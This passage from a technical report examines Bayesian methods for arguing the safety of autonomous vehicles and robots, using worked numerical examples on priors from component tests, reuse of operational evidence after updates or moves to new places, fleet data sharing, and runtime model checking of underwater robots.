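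Learned components have no comparable record yet. The 2020 framework suggests creating one by building a repository of networks developed in similar ways. Evidence from a related setting can also count in part. For example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a weight to a vehicle's safe operation in an earlier environment.

### An illustrative example for one classifier

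This example concerns a classifier alone, so its result is not a claim about any vehicle. Suppose a component assessment gives 97.5% confidence that the classifier gets at most 0.5% of inputs wrong, which is almost exactly the bound that Dong and colleagues published for the Siemens example. The assessor wants 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. With ε = 0.005, θ = 0.975 and a claimed bound p of 0.01, the exact CBI formula gives

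n = ln[(0.99/0.01) × (0.025/0.975)] / ln(0.995/0.99) ≈ 185

The classifier therefore has to handle 185 inputs without an error. A classical test would require 459, so the prior saves 60% of the testing.

This assumes that the component method itself is sound. Suppose the assessor puts only an 80% probability on its assumptions being true, and treats any failure of the assumptions as a failure to meet the goal. Then θ is 0.8 × 0.975, or 78%, and the classifier needs 661 inputs without an error:

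| Trust in the method's assumptions | θ | Error-free inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 185 |
| 95% | 92.6% | 410 |
| 90% | 87.8% | 522 |
| 80% | 78% | 661 |
| Classical test, no prior | None | 459 |

The prior reduces the testing needed only if the assessor's confidence in the assumptions is above about 93%. This is hard to achieve because the image version of the method relies on seven assumptions, and if each has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 21%.

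Treating every failed assumption as a missed goal is cautious, because the classifier might still meet the goal. If the assessor gives it an even chance of doing so, θ rises to 88% and the requirement falls to 517 inputs, but the even chance needs its own justification. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend reducing confidence to allow for doubtful assumptions, though they regard how to calculate the reduction as an open research question.

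If the 97.5% is a classical confidence level from an error-free test, using it as θ amounts to assuming a nearly uniform prior for the component.

In the Siemens example, the prior was wrong. The classifier's held-out error was 1.8%, nearly twice the claimed bound of 1%. A classifier with that error rate has only a 3.5% chance of handling 185 inputs without an error, so the test would very probably expose the problem. But if the assessor had required only 95% confidence, a θ of 97.5% would have been enough, and the false claim would have passed without any test.

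If the classifier makes one error during the test, the floor for its error rate matters, as it did for the car after a fatal crash. The classifier needs about 560 inputs in total with a floor of 1 in 10,000, and about 360 with a floor of 1 in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the floor on how comparable classifiers perform. They cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which errors persisted. A floor above zero should therefore be easier to defend for a detector than for simple software.

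### Extending the example to a vehicle

For a whole vehicle, the assessor needs an upper limit for every link between a wrong label and the hazard, and a probability that each limit is wrong. The figures below are invented, for an underwater vehicle that passes ten assets per mission:

| Link | Upper limit | Chance that the limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a dangerous wrong label | 0.5% | 2.5% |
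| Assets with a wrong label in at least half of their images | 1% | Nothing extra |
| Share of these that the planned path passes too closely | 10% | 5% |
| Share of those close passes that the safety subsystem fails to prevent | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe distances from all other causes, per mission | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |

Misclassification then causes an unsafe distance in at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 of missions, or 1 in 2,000. Adding the other causes gives an ε of 1 in 1,000. Even if the limits tend to be wrong together, the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 17.5%, so θ is at least 82.5%.

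Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the vehicle gets too close in no more than 1 mission in 200. With this prior, CBI requires 348 missions without an unsafe distance, compared with 598 for the classical test. But if the assessor again has only 80% trust in the component method's assumptions, θ falls to 63% and CBI requires 602 missions, four more than the classical test.

Component evidence contributes much less to a claim about deaths on the road. Suppose a car has to avoid one pedestrian per mile and consistently fails to recognise at most 1% of them. To reach Zhao and colleagues' goal of about 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, the rest of the car has to keep deaths to at most one per 100 million such failures. Showing this by provoking errors would take about 300 million trials without a death, and the road test that the prior was supposed to shorten is about that many miles. Most of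 the confidence would therefore have to come from verifying the safety subsystem.

### Using the same data twice

An assessor who uses the same data in both the prior and the likelihood counts the data twice. In the delivery-robot example, 300 missions without failure raised the probability that the robot was good from 50% to 95%. If the assessor then used 95% as a new prior and applied the same 300 missions again, the result would be 99.7%, although the robot had completed no more missions.

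It is easy to count the same evidence twice by accident, once in the prior and once in the likelihood. Dong and colleagues recommend updating the operational profile and the cell size with data from operation. This is a sensible way to keep the component estimate current, but the operational data used to update it should not also count as new evidence in the likelihood. Simulated missions can raise θ or count towards n, but not both. Road miles used to fit a reliability-growth model should likewise be left out of the likelihood if that model supplies the prior. Experts who have watched the operational test may also include its results in their θ without noticing.

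The simplest protection is to fix ε and θ in writing before the operational test starts and use only later data in the likelihood. In Salako and Muhammad's procedure, the assessor likewise forms prior beliefs from evidence gathered before seeing the classifier in operation. If data are scarce, the assessor can split them by date, using the earlier data for the prior and the later data for the test.

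### How far published studies have gone

No published study appears to have derived a posterior for a vehicle all the way from tests of a learned component. Dong and colleagues come closest, but they put no probabilities into their fault tree and set no target for the vehicle. The 2020 framework covers only the neural network. Zhao and colleagues' calculations for cars start with a θ of 90% or 10%, chosen for illustration. Salako and Muhammad say that their bounds for a classifier are not yet linked to hazard rates for a vehicle.

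Some researchers have calculated failure probabilities for whole cars from those of their parts, but they used poor data, which no later calculation can make up for. Richter and colleagues describe an earlier fault tree in which the failure probability for radar came from a 1954 publication, and the values for the camera and lidar came from a source that called its own figures arbitrary.

An underwater vehicle seems the best candidate for a first complete attempt, because its reliability targets are modest and engineers can safely trigger most of its failures. The number of missions is also manageable, since the Mayotte team ran 108 transects in eight days, and at that pace the 348 missions in the example would take about 26 days.

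## Evidence from earlier software versions, other places and other vehicles

When a fleet has a long record, much of it usually comes from earlier software or from places other than the one where the company wants to operate next. Under IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find it reasonable to call this too strict, because small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability. Other rules are more flexible. In the United States, for example, a medical device can get simplified approval if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But such rules don't specify how much weight the old record should get.

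### A theorem for two systems

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to two failure rates, X for the old version of a car and Y for the new one. The same mathematics applies to one version in two cities. About the old version, the assessor states what the one-system theorem requires: a probability θ that X meets the engineering goal ε, and a floor p_l. The new statement links the two versions:

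Pr(Y ≤ X) = φ

Here φ is the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor says nothing else about the new version, except that the same floor applies to it. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a claimed bound p for the new version then has three points:

| Old version | New version | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Just meets the goal (ε) | Just meets the goal (ε) | θ + φ − 1 |
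| Just fails the claim (p) | Just fails the claim (p) | 1 − θ |
| As safe as physically possible (p_l) | Just fails the claim (p) | 1 − φ |

The claim is true only in the top row, so φ has to be larger than 1 − θ for the worst-case confidence to be above zero. Suppose the old version has driven n_A miles without a failure. If the floor is negligible, the distance the new version has to drive without a failure to reach confidence c is

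n_B ≈ {ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)e^(−p × n_A) + 1 − φ)/(θ + φ − 1)] + ε × n_A} / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the car with a 90% prior that needed 69 million fatality-free miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. The old version has driven those 69 million miles, and the company now releases an update:

| Confidence that the update is no worse (φ) | Further fatality-free miles |
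|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 72 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

For φ = 80%, Zhao and colleagues give about 170 million miles, which they read from a graph. The distance grows so quickly because the old record can't reduce the doubt about the update. The 69 million miles cut the weight of the "both bad" case from 10% to 4.7%, but not the 1 − φ weight of the case where only the update is bad. Driving the new version is the only way to reduce that weight.

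An assessor who could directly justify the 90% prior for the new version would need 69 million miles without using the old version's record. In this example, the link to the old version reduces the miles needed only if φ is above about 95%. Zhao and colleagues respond that the theorem doesn't assume such a prior for the new version, and that discarding knowledge may be unwise.

Salako and colleagues let the assessor use both kinds of knowledge. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that each version, taken separately, meets the goal. They round the human death rate to 10⁻⁸ per mile, so a car assessed on its own needs 75.5 million miles. If the assessor's confidence in the improvement, φ, is 95%, the new version needs 51 million miles when the old one has driven 75.5 million, and 17 million when the old one has driven 460 million. But if φ is 80%, the new version needs at least 87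 million miles, however far the old one has driven. The old record therefore helps here only if the assessor is more confident in the improvement than in the goal.

### Why a very long safe record can weaken the case

One would expect more safe driving by the old version to always help the new one. Under the two-system theorem it helps only up to a point. The effect is easiest to see for a farm vehicle with a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of 1 in 1,000, where θ and φ are both 90% and the required confidence is 95%:

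| Failure-free miles of the old version | Failure-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,730 |
| 1,000 | 1,420 |
| 2,000 | 1,320 |
| 10,000 | 2,070 |
| 50,000 | 6,510 |

After 10,000 miles without a failure by the old version, the new version needs more testing than if the old one had never driven.

The old record also changes the relative probability of the two cases in which the old version is good. A vehicle that just meets the goal has only a 0.7% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a failure, while a nearly perfect one is almost certain to do so. The record is therefore strong evidence that the old version was nearly perfect. In the worst-case prior, a nearly perfect old version always comes with a bad new one, because the assessor has not ruled this out. Zhao and colleagues describe the old record as "too good to be true".

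For road deaths, the effect is mostly theoretical. With φ at 99%, the updated version needs no miles of its own once the old version has driven about 93 million miles, and this holds until the old version has driven about 14 billion. A farm robot could drive 10,000 miles in a few months, so its assessor may well run into the problem.

### Improvements that don't depend on how good the old version was

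Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect by requiring a stronger belief. The assessor must assign the same probability φ to the new version being no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate. They call this unconditional improvement.

The difference lies in where φ comes from. Suppose a company replaces one system with another built by better methods, and history shows that systems built by the better methods are no worse in 95% of comparisons. This says little about the case where the old system happened to turn out unusually well. The 95% is an average over all pairs, so it supports only the weaker statement. But suppose that the company keeps the old system and adds an independent safety monitor that can stop the vehicle. The new system then fails only on inputs where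 the old one also failed, so its failure rate can't be higher:

new failure rate = Σ Pr(inputs where both the old system and the monitor fail) ≤ old failure rate

This holds whether the old system was good or bad. The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, covers mistakes in the analysis and the rare cases where an added safety device does harm. Removing a known defect supports a similar claim, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so φ should reflect how often this has happened in comparable projects.

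Under unconditional improvement, more safe operation of the old version never reduces confidence in the new one in the examples that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues calculate. As the old record becomes very long, the worst-case confidence approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n_B / [φ(1 − ε)^n_B + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n_B]

This is the one-system formula with φ in place of θ. If φ is 90%, the new version of the car needs 69 million fatality-free miles, and if φ is 95% or more, it needs none. So even an unlimited record from the old version can't raise confidence in an untested update above φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect φ to often be higher than θ, because extra safety channels rarely reduce safety, while machine-learning systems often fail more than their developers would like. They solved only the limiting case where the old record is very long. Salako and Muhammad describe a follow-up that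 adds prior confidence that the software has no faults. It shows how the earlier record can help when the changed system has little data of its own.

Salako and colleagues warn assessors against trying several versions of the improvement claim and keeping the one that gives the best result, because similar-sounding claims can lead to very different requirements.

### When retraining defeats the argument

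Retraining a learned component usually breaks the argument that the new failures are a subset of the old ones. A repair to conventional software may change a few lines, but retraining can change a detector's answer on any input. The new failure rate is

old failure rate − rate of errors fixed + rate of errors introduced

Both changes depend on the operational profile. In Dong and colleagues' ground robot, adversarial training made the detector perform much worse on the one-way sign but hardly changed its performance on the cross sign, so the loss of performance in operation would depend on which signs the robot meets.

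Retraining also makes it hard to claim unconditional improvement. If the old detector is wrong on 1% of inputs, retraining has plenty of errors to fix, but if it is wrong on only one in a million, there is almost nothing to fix and even a few new errors will make the detector worse. Confidence in the improvement should therefore fall as the old version's record gets better. I think the "too good to be true" effect is a sensible warning for a retrained component, rather than a quirk of the mathematics.

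The purpose of the change matters too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that an update intended to improve a vehicle's performance doesn't necessarily make it safer.

A developer can test a "no worse" claim directly by running both versions on the same labelled recordings and counting the inputs that only the new version gets wrong. If there are none among 30,000 representative inputs, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that new errors affect fewer than 1 input in 10,000. This is useful evidence about common errors, but very weak evidence about errors that might kill someone once in 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues also suggest accelerated testing in simulators, libraries of regression tests (old test cases that every new version has to pass) and restrictions on the training process.

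The company's history of updates can help to set φ, but only if it is long. Under Littlewood and Strigini's (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, the company needs about 20 successful updates in a row to raise φ above the 95% that made the old record worthwhile in the car example. It would also have to know that none of them made the car less safe, which it can check for minor crashes but hardly for deaths.

One way to recover the subset argument is to keep the old detector running beside the new one and brake if either detects a pedestrian. The pair misses only pedestrians that the old detector would have missed. But it produces the false alarms of both detectors, and unnecessary braking can cause crashes, so the argument applies only to missed pedestrians, not to the safety of the car as a whole.

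Retraining can also change how often an imperfect safety subsystem succeeds, so Strigini asks developers who allow learning after deployment to show that this learning doesn't make the subsystem less effective.

### Using the old system's failure rates as the new prior

Instead of applying the two-system theorem, an assessor might use everything known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, prove that this can be optimistic even if the replacement is certainly no worse than the old system.

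In one of their examples, the assessor's distribution for the old system has a mean of about 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, and the new system then handles a number of demands without failing:

| Demands without failure | Expected failure rate, old distribution as prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 12,100 | 1 in 7,200 |
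| 100,000 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 38,000 |

The first column of results follows from ordinary Bayesian updating, and the worst case comes from Littlewood and colleagues. The distribution for the old system gives some probability to very high failure rates, which a test without failures soon rules out. But an improvement may have turned very bad systems into moderately bad ones, which are much more likely to pass the test. Passing then gives less confidence in the replacement than it would in the old system, even though the replacement is better in every case.

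The worst case is much more severe if the assessor has doubts. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any test, the expected failure rate of the new system could be as high as 11%, because a worse replacement could fail every time. Ten demands without failure reduce this worst case to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. Without further evidence, no amount of testing can bring it below 0.1%. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being free of faults, 10,000 demands without failure bring the worst case down to about 1 in 27,000.

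### Moving from a harder place to an easier one

A company can also claim an improvement when the vehicle stays the same and moves to easier conditions. Let tᵢ be the share of encounters of type i and qᵢ the failure rate in them. Then

failure rate = Σ tᵢ × qᵢ

If the trial contains more of the difficult types than the new place, and each qᵢ is the same in both, the failure rate is lower in the new place. For the pedestrian detector that performs poorly in heavy rain, a failure-free record from a rainy city would therefore be conservative evidence of its reliability in a dry one.

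Salako and colleagues note that the argument fails if the assessor has misjudged which types of encounter are difficult, or if encounters of the same type differ between the two places. For example, clear weather in the dry city might mean low sun and strong glare, which were rare in the rainy trial.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies the two-system approach to a car that has driven in a city through the winter and continues into summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and φ is set to 90% on this basis. For each season, the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 scenarios, with 80% prior confidence, and the claim is a rate of 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the evidence from 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the reported confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. The winter scenarios are estimated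 to replace about 120 summer ones.

Both percentages look too high for a worst case. The formula that Salako and colleagues derived for the same kind of prior gives 82.7% and 84.7%, and any prior that fits the assumptions and gives a lower figure disproves a claimed worst case. By their formula, the winter record replaces about 160 summer scenarios. By either calculation, the company has to drive at least six winter scenarios to replace one summer scenario, so the winter record is worth using if it already exists but hardly worth collecting for this purpose.

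### Confidence bootstrapping and the risk of the first stage

A company can also use a small deployment to justify a larger one, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. Their rule for vehicle fleets starts from the probability f that the vehicles have no dangerous faults. It then gives the confidence horizon, which is the amount of future operation that the record so far supports.

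In one example, f is 80% and the company wants at least a 90% chance of no accident in each next stage. The horizon is then three times the past operation. The company runs one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After three months without an accident, it has 13 car-months of experience, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. Because the test phase is short, Bishop and colleagues again treat a very low accident rate as zero.

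The rule can't justify the first month, because it multiplies past experience by three and there is none yet. If f is 80%, the chance of an accident in that month could be as high as 20%, since a faulty car might crash on its first trip. Using only one car limits how many accidents can happen before the company stops the trial, but it doesn't reduce this worst-case probability.

Component tests and closed-track driving can reduce the risk of the first stage by showing how bad a faulty car could be. Suppose they establish that even a faulty car would have no more than one accident per 100,000 kilometres. The chance of an accident in the first 10,000 kilometres is then at most

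0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 1.9%

The risk added by the later stages is limited, because the chance of at least one accident over all stages can't exceed 1 − f, or 20%. All of this depends on f being justified. Bishop and colleagues point out that expensively developed and verified systems have entered service with very serious faults. The control software of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, and early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

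Raising production in steps keeps the confidence horizon longer while the fleet grows. In another example, f is 92%, and five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts to add ten a month. The horizon falls to 10 months as soon as production starts. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months after production starts.

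Strigini points out that bootstrapping limits the risk to the public at each step, but the company may still have to pay for a recall or a grounded fleet if its prior confidence was wrong. The method also assumes that the vehicles don't change. After an update, the company has to justify f again, and it can count the earlier operation only if it can support a claim that the update is an improvement.

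### Sharing data between cars

Cars that run the same software can share their records directly, but they don't all face the same risk. One car may spend most of its time on quiet roads, and another in heavy city traffic. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes a method that combines fleet data with each car's own pattern of use:

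accident rate of this car = Σ (share of its miles in condition i) × (accident rate in condition i)

Popov estimates the share of a car's driving done in each condition from that car's own records. The accident rate in each condition comes from the whole fleet, which has far more experience of it. Popov treats both the shares and the rates as uncertain and updates them separately by Bayes' rule, because a single average rate would hide the differences between cars.

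Suppose a fleet has had 45 crashes in 90 million easy miles and 50 crashes in 10 million difficult ones. Its average is 0.95 crashes per million miles, which would meet a target of one per million. A car that drives half of its miles in difficult conditions has an expected rate of

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.75 crashes per million miles

This is almost three times the fleet average and well above the target. The car's own crash record could not show this, because the car has about a 95% chance of having no crashes in 20,000 miles. But those miles are probably enough to show that about half of its driving is difficult.

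Popov compared three assessments: the manufacturer's assessment of the whole fleet, a car's assessment of itself using only its own data, and a car's assessment of itself using fleet accident rates. Sharing data across the fleet reduced the uncertainty about accident rates much faster than relying on one car's data, and the resulting predictions could differ considerably from those based on that car's data alone. He suggests that a manufacturer could use such results to warn or recall only the cars whose pattern of use invalidates the safety claim, instead of the whole fleet.

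The examples are invented because Popov found no sufficiently detailed accident database in the United States, Britain or Germany. To calculate an accident rate for each condition, a manufacturer would have to record the conditions of every mile, including miles without accidents. The categories also have to reflect what makes driving difficult. If "city traffic" includes both well-lit and dark streets and the detector performs poorly only in the dark, the prediction for a car that mostly drives on dark streets will be too optimistic, however large the fleet.

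## Learning failure rates during a robot's mission

An underwater robot that has lost contact with its operators may have to decide whether to continue its mission. Its pre-launch estimates may no longer match the conditions it is in, so it needs to update them as it works and recalculate its chance of finishing safely. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for doing this, for a robot that searches for a valve panel on the seabed and turns its valves.

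### The mission as a set of states

The mission model, like that of the light-treatment robot, consists of a few states and the probabilities of moving between them. It is a Markov chain, so these probabilities depend only on the present state. The top layer holds normal operations, such as searching for the panel. The middle layer holds unsafe states, such as low visibility, from which the robot can either recover or fail. The bottom layer holds the failure states. Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of reaching a given state, such as "mission complete" or "catastrophic failure".

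Suppose that at each step in muddy water the robot returns to normal searching with probability 0.3 and fails catastrophically with probability 0.00001. If a visit to muddy water can end only in these two ways, it ends in catastrophic failure with probability 0.00001/0.30001, or about 1 in 30,000.

The formula for a real mission is much longer. The model checker derives it before the launch, with symbols in place of the unknown probabilities, so the robot only has to substitute its latest estimates. This saves time and battery power.

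### Updating the frequent events

For events that happen often, Zhao and colleagues start from a prior guess q for the probability and a number m, which says how many observations the guess is worth. After k events in n steps, the updated estimate is

(m × q + k) / (m + n)

Experts can rarely justify exact values for q and m, so the robot uses a range for each and keeps the lowest and highest results. In the valve example, the prior chance of finding the panel on any one step was between 0.01 and 0.10, worth 100 to 300 observations. In 49 earlier simulated missions, the robot found the panel on 85 of 1,566 search steps at one of its two speeds. The new limits are

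(300 × 0.01 + 85) / 1,866 = 0.047 and (300 × 0.10 + 85) / 1,866 = 0.062

The true value in the simulation was 0.05. With all the updated estimates in the model, the robot's chance of completing its next mission was between 85.7% and 96.1%.

These intervals show how much the estimate depends on the prior but leave out random variation in the data, so a robot that treats them as the full uncertainty will be overconfident. One of the seven intervals in the example ran from 0.0014 to 0.0032, although the true probability was 0.001. The published figures are consistent with the event occurring twice in about 1,280 steps, which could easily happen by chance when 1.3 occurrences are expected. A 95% interval from those data alone would run from 0.0002 to 0.0057.

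The intervals usually narrow as data arrive, but they widen when the data contradict the prior. In the 50th mission they widened for most of the first 100 steps, partly because the robot hadn't yet found the panel, and narrowed once it did. Zhao and colleagues treat widening as a warning. If one estimate conflicts with its prior, the water may have changed. If several conflict at once, the robot may be wrong about which state it is in. For example, a robot whose sensor fails to detect muddy water will seem to keep searching without finding either the panel or poor visibility.

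### Events that have not happened yet

Catastrophic failures need another estimator because the robot has normally seen none. Here Zhao and colleagues use CBI, and the assessor states only a probability θ that a catastrophic failure from the unsafe state is impossible. After n steps in that state without one, the expected probability of failure per step is at most about

0.37 × (1 − θ) / (θ × n)

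With θ at 90%, the 49 missions lowered the limit on the failure probability per step to 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value of 1 in 100,000. But the limit would fall below the true value after about 4,100 steps without a failure, and a robot with the true failure probability has a 96% chance of completing that many without failing. In this simulation, the 90% was assigned to failure being impossible, which was false.

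*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) extended both estimators to rates per unit of time, so the model can also calculate durations and energy use. For rare events, the assessor can now give probabilities for any number of ranges, and the method returns a lower limit on the rate as well as an upper one. The lower limit matters for welcome one-off events, such as finishing a difficult task, because the pessimistic assumption for them is a low rate.

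### Cleaning the chains of a wind farm

The framework was tested on a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains on floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail, or seriously damage the chain or the robot. After a failure, the robot can try again or move on.

The robot records how long it has spent cleaning, how many attempts have failed and that no damage has occurred. It treats failed attempts as frequent events, and damage and the successful cleaning of a particular chain as one-off events. It assumes that the rates for inspecting, travelling and preparing a new attempt are known.

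Before each attempt, the robot checks every plan for the remaining chains. A plan must keep the chance of catastrophic damage to 5% or less and the expected energy use within what is left in the battery. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that cleans the most chains. At the third chain it had eight plans that began with cleaning that chain:

| Attempt at chain 3 | Plans that passed | Chains to clean in the chosen plan | Result |
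|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | Failed |
| Second | 7 | 3 | Failed |
| Third | 5 | 3 | Succeeded |

Each failed attempt used energy and made the robot's forecast worse. The forecast ranges for both safety and energy use widened after every failure, even though the robot had more data. Zhao and colleagues explain that the estimated cleaning rate falls faster than the estimated damage rate, so the model predicts longer cleaning, with more time in which damage could occur. In another series of attempts, the most ambitious plan met the safety limit three times but not the fourth time. No other plan met the limit then either, so the robot skipped the chain.

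Model checking takes almost all the computing time, and each extra chain doubles the number of plans. With 20 chains, the robot would have to check about half a million plans at the first chain.

### From an updated rate to a range for mission success

A simpler version of this mission, with invented numbers, shows how the pieces fit together. A robot has to clean three chains and may try each one twice. Cleaning succeeds at a known rate of 0.1 per minute. Experts put the rate of failed attempts between 0.01 and 0.03 per minute, and consider this worth 50 to 200 minutes of observation. The robot then records 6 failures in 300 minutes of cleaning. The formula is the same as before, with minutes in place of steps:

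lowest rate = (200 × 0.01 + 6) / 500 = 0.016 per minute

highest rate = (200 × 0.03 + 6) / 500 = 0.024 per minute

An attempt succeeds if success comes before failure, which has probability 0.1/(0.1 + failure rate), or 81% to 86%. With two tries per chain, the chance of cleaning all three is

(1 − (1 − 0.81)²)³ to (1 − (1 − 0.86)²)³

or about 89% to 94%. Before the 300 minutes of data the range was 85% to 98%.

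Damage is an additional risk. Suppose the assessor was 90% sure that the damage rate is at most one per million minutes. After 300 minutes without damage, the upper limit on the expected rate is about 0.00014 per minute. The three chains need about 29 minutes of cleaning, so the chance of damage is at most about 0.4%.

After one minute without a failure, the same formula would have put the risk of damage above 60%, because the assessor's remaining 10% of probability could lie on very high failure rates. The method is therefore of little use until the robot has some record from earlier missions or tests.

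Now suppose the robot had recorded 18 failures in the 300 minutes, or 0.06 per minute. The interval would be 0.040 to 0.056, twice as wide as before but still below the observed rate.

### Discarding data that no longer apply

If conditions have changed, the best remedy is to drop the old data. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, use the widening of an interval as the trigger. The program then looks for the step at which the change most plausibly happened. For each candidate step x in a record of w steps, it calculates

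L(x) = a^N × (1 − a)^(x−N) × b^M × (1 − b)^(w−x−M)

where N and M are the numbers of events before and after x, and a and b are the frequencies of the event in the two parts. A high L(x) means that a change at x explains the record well. The program builds a new prior from the data after the change and recalculates the estimates from that point on.

They tried this on simulated data, with a prior range of 0.2 to 0.4 for the event's probability:

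| True probability | Change at step | Alarm at step | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 500 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 500 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 500 | None | None |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 100 | 131 | 93 |
| 0.3 to 0.7, back to 0.3 at step 600 | 500 | None | None |
| 0.3 throughout | None | None | None |

The program accurately estimates when changes occurred but can take a long time to detect them. It reports a change only when the frequency over the whole record leaves the prior range, so a long good record delays the detection of worse conditions. For a jump from 0.3 to 0.7, detection takes about a third as many steps as the robot had already completed under the old conditions, which agrees well with the delays of 190 and 31 steps in the table. After 15,000 normal steps, it would take about 5,000 more.

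Using only the latest 500 steps solves much of this problem, and it also let the program detect the small change from 0.3 to 0.4. With a narrower prior, the program detected the start of the brief change. But using both settings together produced four false alarms on data with no change.

The program builds the new prior from the observations made after the change and then updates it with the same observations. Counting them twice makes the resulting interval narrower than it should be.

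In a simulated ocean survey, a sensor dropped from 6 readings per second to 2 after 300 seconds. The program detected the change at 358 seconds and estimated that it had happened at 299 seconds. By the time of detection, the robot was no longer taking the required 20 accurate readings per 10 metres, so it had to change which sensors it used. It could also go back over the stretch it had covered between the change and its detection.

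This kind of change-point detection works only for frequent events. If muddy water makes serious damage more likely, the damage will still be too rare to reveal the change, and the damage-free hours in clear water will continue to lower the estimated damage rate. Someone has to decide in advance which changes in conditions make those hours irrelevant.

### Where the errors of a learned component enter

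None of these three studies gives a learned component an error rate of its own. The chain-cleaning model, for instance, has a fixed probability that a chain is clean, and assumes that the robot recognises a dirty one. Suppose instead that an image classifier makes this judgement, that 60% of chains need cleaning, and that the classifier passes between 2% and 8% of those as clean. The chance that the robot leaves at least one of six chains dirty without noticing is then between

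1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.02)⁶ = 7% and 1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.08)⁶ = 26%

The robot can't narrow this range during the mission. It can count failed cleaning attempts because it detects them, but it gets no feedback on which of its labels were wrong. The error rate has to come from labelled tests or from people who check the recordings afterwards.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) put such test results into a mission model of a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its detector detects it. In their synthetic example, the detection rate is 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 82% at 20 metres. They divide the distance into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each.

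These intervals cover only the average rate in a bin. The true rate changes with distance, rising from 38% at 40 metres to 62% at 30 metres, so Cleaveland and colleagues widen each interval by the estimated change across its bin. With this widening, the calculated range for the chance of stopping in time included the true value at every bin width they tried, rather than only when the bins were very small. Smaller bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their intervals are wider to begin with. With ten bins and 95% confidence overall, a bin where the detector found the obstacle in 50 of 100 images has an interval of about 36% to 64% before any widening.

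Lighting, as well as distance, can affect a detector's performance. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet, a perception system for taxiing aircraft, performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. A model built from daytime images could therefore be badly wrong at night.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, check before deployment whether earlier estimates of perception error rates still hold in a new environment. They first build a model with intervals for the error rates in each state and use it to calculate a lower limit on the probability of a safe run. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and, starting from a uniform prior, calculate the posterior probability that the new error rates lie inside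 the original intervals. The result is a two-part claim, such as "we are 90% confident that at least 99% of runs are safe".

This method directly tests whether component evidence still holds in a new place, which few other methods do. Its weakness is how it combines the probabilities for the separate states. Peper and colleagues prefer the median, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But a median of 90% allows nearly half of the states to have lower probabilities, perhaps including the state just before a collision. Their more cautious option, the lowest probability, can still be too high for a safety claim about the whole system, which needs the probability that all states lie inside their intervals. If each of 100 states has a 99% chance of doing so, and the states are independent, the chance that all of them do is only 37%.

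### Decisions during a mission and approval before it

Robots already use this kind of model to choose their actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes how the control software of mobile robots in offices and care homes repeatedly runs such checks as the robots' maps change. The estimates can be rough for this purpose, because the robot has to choose between cleaning a chain and skipping it, and an error that affects all plans equally may not change the choice. A mistake on the cautious side leads to another trip.

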